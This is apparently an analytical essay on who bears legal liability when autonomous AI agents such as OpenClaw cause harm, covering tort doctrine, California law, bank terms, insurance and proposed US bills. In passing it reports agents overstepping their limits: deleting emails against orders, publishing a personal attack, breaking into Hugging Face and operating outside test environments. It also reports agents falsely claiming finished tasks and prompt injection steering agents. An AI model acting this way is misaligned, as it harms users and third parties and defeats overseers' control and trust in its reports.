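The model company trains the model that picks each action. It can make the model better at resisting hidden instructions and close accounts that people misuse. Its best defence is probably that it supplies a component, just as a steelmaker is not normally liable for a badly designed ladder. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in building it into the product and this made the product defective.

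The deletions from Summer Yue's inbox show how hard it can be to separate a fault in the component, the model, from a fault in the product, OpenClaw. If compressing the conversation removed her order not to act, the model that requested the deletions may never have received it, which suggests a fault in OpenClaw's design. But a model probably wrote the summary too, and a good summary would have kept the order, so a model may also be at fault.

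### When a user who ignored the warning is at fault

California's general negligence statute makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness caused the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, quotes this as the starting point. A user is therefore not at fault merely because a notice told them to stay away. The maker must show that a reasonably careful person would have acted differently and that the user's carelessness contributed to the loss.

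A retiree might ignore the setup notice, open the agent's control page to the internet without a password, and lose his files when a stranger takes over the agent. Because his lack of skill led directly to the loss, a jury could fairly give him a large share of the blame. If he instead loses the files because the agent drops his instructions during a long conversation, as Yue's did, an expert would have lost them too. The maker could still argue that the retiree would have avoided the loss by obeying the notice, but courts tend to reject that reasoning. An unlicensed driver, for example, is not to blame for a collision that a careful licensed driver could not have avoided.

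Fault of this kind usually reduces a claim. It can defeat the claim if state law bars recovery once the user's share of fault reaches a set level, or if the court decides that the maker had no duty to protect the user from that risk. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the California Supreme Court ruled against a woman who had hurt her hand in a game of touch football, because careless contact is part of the game. Defendants still have a duty not to increase the risks beyond those inherent in the activity.

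OpenClaw's maintainers could cite their January question, in which they called the tool "inherently risky". Prompt injection is the risk most likely to count as inherent, since nobody knows how to remove it from an agent that reads strangers' messages. The lack of an approval step is much less likely to count, because the maintainers already ship one and leave it off. Courts have applied the inherent-risk rule mostly to sports and recreation, and might not extend it to office software.

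The same notice is also evidence against the maker. Under section 8 of the Restatement's volume on dividing liability, juries consider how aware each party was of the risk and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. A user who read that a bad prompt could trick the agent knew something about the danger, but the maintainers who wrote the sentence knew it earlier and in far more detail. Shadow's "far too dangerous" remark is worse for them because it appeared in a chat room that many users never visited, so it is evidence of what a leading maintainer believed but very little evidence of what those users knew. A claimant might also use the remark to argue for gross negligence or punitive damages, although publicly telling people to stay away is poor evidence of indifference to their safety.

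If the victim is a stranger, the user's fault doesn't reduce the claim, but it does affect how the defendants split the damages. Suppose the retiree's agent floods a neighbour's flat. The neighbour did nothing wrong and can recover in full, and the maintainers would point to the notice and argue that the retiree should pay most of the damages. Supporting that argument may be the most valuable use of an expert-only disclaimer for a maker, and it requires no waiver.

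### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. The governor approved the bill that created the section, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and the section took effect in January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

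The word "used" extends the ban to hosts and users, so MJ Rathbun's operator could not argue in his defense that the agent had decided on the article by itself. OpenClaw's maintainers might reply that they developed a gateway and that the AI belongs to someone else. The bill defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The model does the inferring, but it cannot delete an email without the gateway, so a court could reasonably treat the two as one system.

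Under the statute, claimants must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The final text lets a defendant present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

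A maintainer therefore cannot argue "the agent did it", but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the host had switched the approvals off. In practice, the foreseeability argument may differ little from the banned one. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The ban does not mention warnings or licences, so an expert-only disclaimer has the same legal effect in California as before.

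An early test is a lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. LASST cites section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

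The case may end without a ruling on the section. LASST wants court orders rather than damages and must first show that it was injured itself. For that, it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. The computer crime law also requires knowing access, and a statute that removes a defence does not prove what OpenAI knew. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised a similar problem before a Senate subcommittee about the federal hacking statute, which requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case can't show how to divide blame between a maker and a separate user.

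### Finding where the agent left its task

Yao offers a method for dividing it. He proposes that courts look at the particular step that did the harm, using the log of what the user typed and what the agent did, and ask four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
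4. Was the step irreversible, legally significant, outside the user's ordinary environment or likely to affect a third party, and did the agent take it without asking?

If the step served the user's goal by a means the user never approved, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer is generally not liable for the roofer's careless methods, because the homeowner left the methods to the roofer. If the agent replaced the user's goal with a new one, Yao compares it to a delivery driver who leaves the route to visit a friend and has an accident on the way, for which the employer is usually not liable. In both situations, he would place liability mainly on the developer or the business that deployed the agent, though a user who knowingly gave it broad authority may share the blame. Where a person controls every step, Yao would apply the ordinary rules on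 defective products and warnings.

Yao applies this to the article about Scott Shambaugh in stages. The operator's goal, to fix bugs and blog about the work, was lawful. Yao thinks the agent drifted from this goal when it responded to a rejected code change with a personal attack. This is debatable, since the rejection was part of the work and the operator had asked for frequent posts. The publication is easier to classify, because it affected a third party and nobody reviewed it.

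He concludes that a developer may bear primary liability for a tool that allows this, and that the operator's share depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and which warning signs he ignored. On the facts Shambaugh collected, the operator's share should be large, because the operator had discouraged the agent from consulting him and did not stop it after the article was published.

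The contractor comparison is the weakest part of the framework. When a homeowner isn't liable for a careless roofer's work, the victim can still claim from the roofer, who can be sued and can buy insurance. An AI agent can't be sued or buy insurance, so Yao holds the developer liable instead, a policy choice that the comparison doesn't justify by itself. The Restatement (Third) of Agency starts from the opposite position and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Yao also groups developers, tool providers and deployers together, so he gives little help with dividing a loss among OpenClaw's maintainers, a host and a model company.

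Yao also acknowledges that he has not tested the framework against court decisions, that it relies mainly on American law, and that users may get into the habit of approving every confirmation. The framework also needs a reliable log, which the party most likely to be sued often controls. Yao would let courts hold missing records against that party. With OpenClaw, however, the log is usually on the user's own computer, so the rule would often count against the person who lost the emails.

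### The chair of the FTC on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose". He regards an agent as a tool and places responsibility on the people who give it instructions. Hennis also reports Ferguson as saying that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems carrying out their instructions.

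That description fits some incidents badly. Yue told the agent to do nothing. The LASST complaint, citing a report by the evaluation group METR, alleges that some of the OpenAI agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If liability follows the instruction, it is unclear who is liable when the agent does what the instruction forbade.

Ferguson was probably thinking of companies that build and run their own agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. Ferguson's record is more encouraging for a maker whose users give the instructions. Two years earlier, he had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what others might do with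 a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025. Ferguson's Austin remarks were not a rule, and they don't bind a court dividing a private loss.

### How banks pass the loss to customers

Banks have begun to assign responsibility through their customer terms. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest American banks were turning away agents that logged in with a customer's details. Outside agents could view accounts but not move money on their own. Wells Fargo then added a section on outside agents to its online banking terms, effective 24 November. Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo customers must bear the consequences of what their agents do in the account, including the agents' mistakes. He notes that several big banks have tightened their terms while building their own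 AI assistants.

Federal law limits such terms. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who loses a card or password is generally liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and at most $500 if they take longer. They can be liable for more if they don't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it. A bank can't raise these limits by contract or because the customer was careless. It also has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised.

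But the protection covers only unauthorised transfers, which exclude most mistakes by an agent. If a customer gives someone the means of access to an account, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The official commentary applies this rule even to a relative who takes more than the customer allowed. *Banks Lock Out AI Agents and Shift Losses to Customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) therefore describes Regulation E as turning a shared password into a transfer of liability. The customer would lose even by arguing that software is not a "person" to whom anyone can give a password, because the bank would answer that the customer then made the transfer personally, using a tool.

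The customer has a better argument in a case of prompt injection, where a thief hides instructions in an email and the agent sends the thief $3,000. The customer can argue that the thief started the transfer and never had permission. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. The bank would reply that the agent used the password and the thief never obtained it. No court seems to have decided the point. It is sensible for the customer to tell the bank at once that the agent's access has ended, because later transfers by the agent should then count as unauthorised.

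Credit cards have a separate $50 limit, which also depends on whether the user of the card had authority. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the protections for purchases by agents "murky". None of these rules would have helped Sebastian Heyneman, who paid the Davos organisers himself. A bank's terms don't protect the maker either, because a customer who has to bear a loss under those terms can still try to claim it from the maintainers or the host. The obstacle to that claim is the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

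### Who can pay

How much of the $7,000 the florist collects depends on what the defendants can pay. If the maintainers have no money, the host must pay their $2,000 under joint liability. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, she collects $5,000 and loses the other $2,000. Claimants' lawyers therefore have a strong reason to look for even slight fault in a large host or a model company.

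Unpaid maintainers may have few assets, and American law partly shields some of them. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects volunteers of a qualifying non-profit organisation from liability for ordinary negligence in their work for it, but not for gross negligence or recklessness. If the OpenClaw foundation qualifies, its unpaid contributors are better protected than Peter Steinberger was when he ran a weekend project with no organisation behind it, but the Act does not protect the foundation itself.

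Insurance can supply the money if the policy covers harm done by AI agents. Ordinary business liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they might pay for the dead flowers but not for a mistaken sponsorship deal. Insurers are also narrowing these policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and a small host may not notice that its policy has one until it makes a claim. A private user's home insurance often covers accidental damage to other people's property, but it usually excludes business activities.

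Some insurers see a market in AI liability. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, which announced a policy for small businesses in March 2026. He suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that keep good logs and ask before risky steps, and more for agents that act without limits. An insurer might also ask a host whether its customers are the people the maker's notice describes, and set the premium accordingly. To protect victims when a defendant has neither money nor insurance, Yao suggests compulsory insurance or a no-fault compensation fund.

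## Judge whether leaving the loss with the user is fair

A court can enforce a disclaimer that is unfair or disregard one that is fair. An American court would probably hold a professional developer to the disclaimer in OpenClaw's MIT licence even if he had never thought about what an agent could do to his files. A German court would disregard the same clause even if the user was a security engineer who had read it, understood it and thought it reasonable.

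*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that the state takes a side even when it holds no one liable. If the victim of a car accident has strong friends who try to take compensation from the driver by force, the state will stop them. It has sided with the driver, and it needs a reason for that just as it would for making the driver pay.

The possible reasons apply very differently to three invented victims. An engineer reads in OpenClaw's setup notice that a bad prompt can trick the agent, runs the agent on her everyday laptop anyway, and loses her files when it follows an instruction hidden in an email. A florist pays a host that advertises to people without technical skills, the host's installation script accepts the notice for her, and her agent switches off her cold room. A patient who has never heard of OpenClaw gets sicker when a stranger's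 agent cancels his hospital appointment.

### Whether the user consented

Respect for the engineer's choice is a good reason to leave the loss with her. She knew the danger, wanted the benefits and could have said no. If she can make the maintainers pay anyway, they cannot offer her the tool on terms she would have been happy to accept.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent. In the first, a person authorises something intentionally, with substantial understanding and free from other people's control. The second is whatever an institution's rules accept as consent, such as a signature on a hospital form. The engineer's "yes" was probably consent in both senses. The retiree who guessed at the meaning of "security hardening" consented in the second sense but perhaps not in the first. The florist consented in neither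 sense, and nobody asked the patient anything.

The legal doctrine of assumption of risk is supposed to require real consent. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) criticise courts for applying it without asking realistically whether the victim had the necessary knowledge and choice (*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an American article on strict liability).

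Even a careful user may overlook the consequences of being unable to sue an AI agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. A user who expects an AI agent to carry only the ordinary risks of hiring an assistant gives up that claim without noticing.

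The maintainers have a better argument that does not depend on consent. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a city that has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn the residents, but one resident goes in out of curiosity and is harmed. Scanlon thinks this resident has no complaint against the city if it did enough to give people a good opportunity to avoid the danger. On this view, a beginner has no complaint against the maintainers if they clearly told beginners to stay away and made it easy to do so, even if the beginner did not understand prompt injection.

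This seems to me to be the best moral case for an expert-only disclaimer, but it depends on the maker having done "enough".

The city put up a fence as well as signs, and it had to move the waste. If the maintainers could prevent much of the harm by making an easy change to a default setting, a warning alone is a weak defense, especially since many people click past warnings. The florist never saw a warning, so she had little opportunity to avoid the danger, and the patient had none.

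### Whether a gift should cost the giver anything

Steinberger and the other maintainers gave OpenClaw away, and it seems ungrateful to accept a free tool and then demand damages from the person who made it. One careless line of code can also reach hundreds of thousands of machines. The volunteer who wrote it could owe far more in damages than they gained from the project, and they have no customers to spread the cost across.

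This argument works well against the engineer, but not against the florist or the patient. The florist paid for her agent. Her host received the gift and sold a service built on it, so it can't claim the leniency people owe a giver. The patient was injured without having received any gift. Similarly, a man who gives his nephew a car with bad brakes can't use the fact that it was a gift as a defense against a pedestrian it injures.

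A volunteer's lack of money is a reason to look for someone else who can pay, such as a host or an insurer. It doesn't show that the patient should bear the loss, since he may be just as poor and gained nothing from the tool.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi helped found the economic analysis of accident law. He and Hirschoff propose that a court should ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party then bears the loss, which gives it a reason to make the comparison well. The court should not try to work out for itself whether a precaution was worth its cost.

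They show what can go wrong under other rules with an accident that costs $100, which the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim's carelessness defeats any claim, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will spend $50 rather than bear the loss. Society then pays $45 more than it needed to. A disclaimer that defeats every novice's claim could have the same effect if the maintainers leave a default unchanged while each novice tries to learn computer security. The result could be worse than in the example, which assumes that everyone foresees the accident. A novice who doesn't foresee it won't spend the $50, so the accident happens.

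The maker's $5 has to include the inconvenience to experts, although even a small share of novices can justify that cost.

In another of their examples, a product makes the user's leg fall off in 0.0001% of cases. A clear warning is of little use to buyers who can't tell whether they are at risk. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sells an accurate test with the product and there are good alternatives, the buyer may become the better person to decide. Calabresi and Hirschoff would more readily leave the loss with the buyer of a cosmetic than with a patient who needs the only drug that can save their life.

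The maintainers could make good use of this. An agent is much more like a cosmetic than a life-saving drug, because most people can keep answering their own email. But the maintainers lack an accurate test, and Shadow's command-line test is not accurate.

The engineer resembles another character in the article, a zoologist who enters a tiger's cage to study its habits. The zoologist may be acting reasonably, but is still better placed than the tiger's owner to decide whether the research is worth the danger. The engineer likewise knew what was on her laptop and could have used a spare machine, whereas the maintainers can't remove prompt injection.

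In the florist's case, the cheapest avoider is probably the host, which chose the settings and could have kept the agent away from the cold room. If a court is unsure, Calabresi and Melamed suggest placing the cost on whoever can most easily pay the right party to act. That also points to the host, because it already deals with its customers and could pay the maintainers for a safer design, while the florist would have trouble finding out whom to pay.

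The patient could not have prevented the cancellation. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a lawnmower with a warning not to use it where there are stones. They think the warning should not free the manufacturer from liability to a passer-by hit by a stone, or even to the user, because manufacturers often expect users to ignore such warnings. Either the agent's user or its maker should pay the patient, depending on who could more easily have stopped the cancellation. That was probably the user if they gave the agent access to a hospital's booking system and went to bed.

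Some legal theorists reject this approach. *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (Calabresi, 2014) describes a revival of the view that accident law is a private matter between the injured person and the injurer, concerned with making good a loss or redressing a wrong. On that view, being able to prevent harm cheaply isn't enough to make someone liable for it. A plumber walking past a flooded house may be able to stop the leak for less than anyone else, but doesn't owe the owner for the damage. This is a fair objection to using cost alone, and Calabresi and Melamed themselves allow for distribution and other considerations of justice. But the objection helps the maintainers less than the plumber, because they wrote the software that did the damage and chose its default behaviour.

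### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they wrongly shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and put off repairs.

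People who supervise agents can face a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which their OpenClaw agents reported finishing a task when they had not, such as saying that confidential information was gone when it was still accessible. A user who relies on such a report has wrong information about what the agent did, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to notice that the task was unfinished.

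Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Summer Yue spoke of her own "rookie mistake", although the agent had ignored her orders. An expert-only notice could encourage the same self-blame in people who know much less than she does. The florist may decide that she should never have bought such a thing, and may not ask why the host gave an agent control of her cold room.

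The comparison is limited because Elish's operators worked with equipment their employers had chosen, while an OpenClaw user decides whether to install the tool, what it may access and whether to watch it. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to respond without asking him. Someone who deliberately gives up control shouldn't escape blame by pointing out how little he had. The engineer isn't in a crumple zone either, since the danger that hurt her was the one she had accepted.

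### What open-source developers think they owe

The best evidence of how developers see the question comes from deepfake software rather than autonomous agents. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The project publicly opposed pornography made without consent, and the researchers chose it partly because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Eleven volunteers from one project can't represent all developers, but their arguments are familiar.

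Several of them relied on "Freedom 0", the principle that anyone may run free software for any purpose. A leader said the project could do nothing about misuse because of its licence, although he had helped choose that licence. Others thought that deepfakes would spread with or without them, or compared themselves to makers of paint and canvas. The one form of control they were willing to use was refusing technical help to people making pornography. Steinberger did something similar when he turned beginners away on Discord.

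The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke asks whether such arguments are "comforting fictions". Freedom 0, at least, does constrain maintainers. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that open-source licences may not discriminate against persons or groups, so the maintainers could not limit OpenClaw's licence to experts and still call it open source. But Freedom 0 concerns what users may do, so it doesn't require maintainers to choose a dangerous default. Users would still be free to change a safe one.

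The comparison with paint is weaker for agents than for deepfakes. Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how developers built a system, which they can fix without changing its purpose, from harm caused by the use itself. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake is working properly, and what's wrong is what the user wanted. Yue's aim, a tidy inbox, was harmless. An agent that does what its user forbade is much more like defective paint that burns through the canvas.

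Some participants also thought technical restrictions were pointless, because anyone can remove them from open code. One disagreed, and said restrictions would stop many people who wanted the end result and had no interest in how the software worked. Restrictions are even more likely to work on novices using an agent, because they have no bad purpose and so no reason to remove a safeguard that protects them.

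### Whether liability would drive useful software away

If volunteers had to pay for every accident, some would stop publishing. Others would publish anonymously or leave the work to large companies, and everyone who benefits from free software would lose something. The people best able to improve a risky tool might be the first to stop working on it.

It is hard to know how large this effect would be. A moderator of the deepfake project told the researchers that giving up its open-source status to control how people used it would "kill the project" and reduce the free help it received. His answer shows how much contributors value openness, but he was predicting the effect of a stricter licence, not liability, and nobody tested the prediction. Another leader worried that people would copy the code into a new project without the restrictions or the ethical guidelines. Liability could have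 a similar result if careful maintainers left and careless ones who could not pay damages took over.

Calabresi and Hirschoff consider the same worry about drug companies. If liability would lead the companies to make too few medicines, they would much rather have the government subsidise the companies than deny the victims' claims. This reasoning applies strongly to the patient. If free agent software is good for society, society can help pay for its accidents, and there is no obvious reason why one sick man should bear the whole loss.

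The maintainers can fairly answer that no such subsidy exists. A judge who rules for the patient cannot create one, and a volunteer may have to pay. This is a good reason to limit what unpaid contributors owe for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't justify the same limit for a host that charges its customers, because liability would only make the host's price reflect the harm its service does.

### Whether wider use changes what the maker owes

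Suppose a landowner puts up a sign by her deep pond that says "strong swimmers only". If a few of her friends swim there, the sign is probably enough. If a hundred families start coming every weekend without her knowledge, she has done nothing worse than before. Once she knows about them, she should at least put a rope across the deep end if rope is cheap. If she then advertises the pond for family picnics, she can hardly rely on the sign when a child gets into trouble. If she charges for parking, she can afford a lifeguard.

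The software's spread alone therefore makes a precaution more valuable without making the maker blameworthy for having left it out. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that contributors to open-source AI cannot realistically foresee every use they would want to allow or forbid, and that the risk grows as actual use departs from the use for which a model was trained and tested. Both points support leniency towards Steinberger for the version he released in November 2025. They also give a maker a reason to review the design after learning that its users have changed.

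The duty that comes with knowledge alone can be modest, which matters because it seems unfair for strangers to create work for a volunteer by ignoring his warning. The duty might require a safer default, a clearer warning, or an announcement that the project can't support so many beginners, without making him pay for every loss they suffer.

A rule based on what makers know could also reward them for not finding out how their software is used. A leader of the deepfake project sometimes learned about pornographic uses from crash logs, and said he tried not to read those details because he only wanted to improve the software. If knowledge creates duties, he has a reason to stop collecting the logs, which would also make the software worse. A better rule would treat a maker as knowing what it could easily have learned, such as what people ask every day in its own support channel.

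By February 2026 Steinberger knew that beginners were ignoring his advice, and from then on the maintainers owed them precautions that took little effort. With the August release, the maintainers invited people to share the tool with their families, so it would then be unfair to answer a parent's complaint with a notice meant for engineers. The argument from profit applies mainly to hosts. Wider use makes little difference to the engineer, who would have taken the same risk with only fifty users on OpenClaw.

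## Compare the proposed AI liability laws

Lawmakers could settle many of these questions by statute. Four proposals in the US Congress deal directly with who pays for harm done by AI, but none has become law. The European Commission withdrew a similar proposal, and the European Parliament is split over whether to replace it.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns agents that hack computers. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), which would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would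 instead shield developers from liability when licensed professionals use their tools.

The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act were both still in Senate committees in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* and *RISE Act of 2025*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to start again, although sponsors often reintroduce the same text.

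The table compares these proposals with the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

| Proposal and status | Who is liable | Is fault needed? | Can a contract waive liability? | Open-source makers | Effect of an expert user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (in committee) | Developers, and sometimes whoever runs the system | Not for a dangerous defect | No | No exemption | Warnings need only suit the tool's ordinary user |
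| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Yes | Not against a stranger who accepted no terms | Depends on who counts as a developer | Could make it easier to prove that the user was reckless |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developers | No | Not against a stranger who accepted no terms | Depends on who counts as a developer | Probably little if the victim is a stranger |
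| RISE Act (in committee) | Professionals stay liable; developers are immune | Recklessness or wilful misconduct ends the immunity | Not addressed | No special rule | Decisive if the user is a licensed professional serving a client |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault under national law | Yes, but with easier proof | Left to national law | No exemption | Easier to prove a case against professional users than private ones |

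### Who would have to pay

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines a developer as anyone, paid or not, who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for their own use or other people's. An unincorporated group counts as a person, so OpenClaw's volunteers would be developers. This would be true even though the AI model belongs to someone else, because the definition of an AI system includes software that merely helps to carry out actions.

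The bill's list of harms includes financial and reputational injury, which ordinary product liability does not cover. Sebastian Heyneman could therefore claim his nearly 4,000 euros from the maker of his agent, and Scott Shambaugh could claim for the damage to his name, if they proved the rest of their cases. But only individuals and attorneys general may sue, so an American gym could not bring its own claim over a hacked booking system, even though the bill's opening findings mention harm to businesses.

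A claimant could sue over careless design, careless warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Liability for such a defect is strict, but the claimant must still prove the defect, so the rule is milder than strict liability for keeping a tiger. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, observes that the sponsors adopted familiar doctrines but changed them in important ways. For example, someone who alleges careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed, but the sponsors did not clearly extend this requirement to strict liability claims.

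Courts could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that judges can already reason this way. If a self-driving car runs a red light, they don't need to see its data to infer fault. A deleted mailbox is less clear evidence of a defect, because the user might have asked for the deletion.

The bill treats anyone who runs an AI system as a "deployer", including a retiree who uses OpenClaw at home. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. If the retiree's defective agent cancels a stranger's hospital appointment and the volunteers who wrote the software have no money, the patient could claim from the retiree,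 even if the retiree had been careful. A host can insure against this risk and add the cost to its price, but the rule is harsh for a private user.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is much narrower. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, whose intent requirement is hard to apply to an agent acting alone. As 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Two days before the bill's announcement, Hawley spoke of making firms liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The announced test for developers is closer to ordinary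 negligence, which would be easier to prove.

If American law applied to the Australian gym case, that test could count against OpenClaw's maintainers. Peter Steinberger said afterwards that the same thing could happen with any similar tool, which is good evidence that he now knows agents can hack. Andrew, the user, would be harder to hold liable, because he asked to move up a waiting list and probably did not expect a break-in. If a maker warned that agents may attack other systems, it would be harder to believe that the next user did not know.

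The CLAIM Act would help the patient most. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. How far it goes beyond the AI LEAD Act depends on whether third parties would still have to prove a defect. The definition of "developer" also matters to OpenClaw's maintainers. If it means the company that trained the model, they would face little risk, but if it includes whoever writes the agent software, they could owe damages even if they took every precaution a careful volunteer could take.

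### Licences and unpaid makers

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would forbid, and make unenforceable, terms that waive any right or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI system. The "as is" clause in OpenClaw's MIT licence probably would not survive this. The ban on waiving rights has no exception for reasonable terms, so although the maintainers could argue that a total exclusion is reasonable when volunteers give software away, that argument would apply only to the ban on limiting liability.

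Publishing the clause would itself be a violation, and the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties for it. Hosts could not delete the clause and keep distributing OpenClaw, because the MIT licence lets them copy the software only if they keep the whole licence text. Congress could fix this by making the clause unenforceable against injured people without penalising anyone for printing it.

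A ban on waivers also affects contracts between companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that developers of the most powerful models use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, which can do little to test or fix those models. A host that accepted such terms could owe a florist for her dead flowers and have no claim against the model company, even if the model was at fault. Section 201 would let the host bring that claim.

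The AI LEAD Act makes no exception for open-source software, whereas the EU's product liability rules exempt free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. National Law Review notes concerns about due process and fairness. These concerns are particularly serious for a hobbyist who gave away code in 2025 believing that the licence limited the risk, and who cannot now take the copies back.

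Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. That worry is more plausible for volunteers than for large companies, which can buy insurance and raise prices to cover the risk. Several Republican senators on Hawley's subcommittee also warned against falling behind China. But the AI LEAD Act would also apply to Chinese systems offered in the United States, and foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive legal papers. Collecting damages in China would still be difficult, so the burden on American and Chinese developers might not be equal in practice.

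### Licensed professionals under the RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) comes closest to giving an expert-only disclaimer the force of law. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. This goes further than the learned intermediary rule, which protects drug makers only against claims about warnings, because the immunity would also cover claims about careless design.

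A learned professional must have specialised training, hold a licence or other official authorisation, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, lists physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisers as examples and stresses that they remain responsible for their advice.

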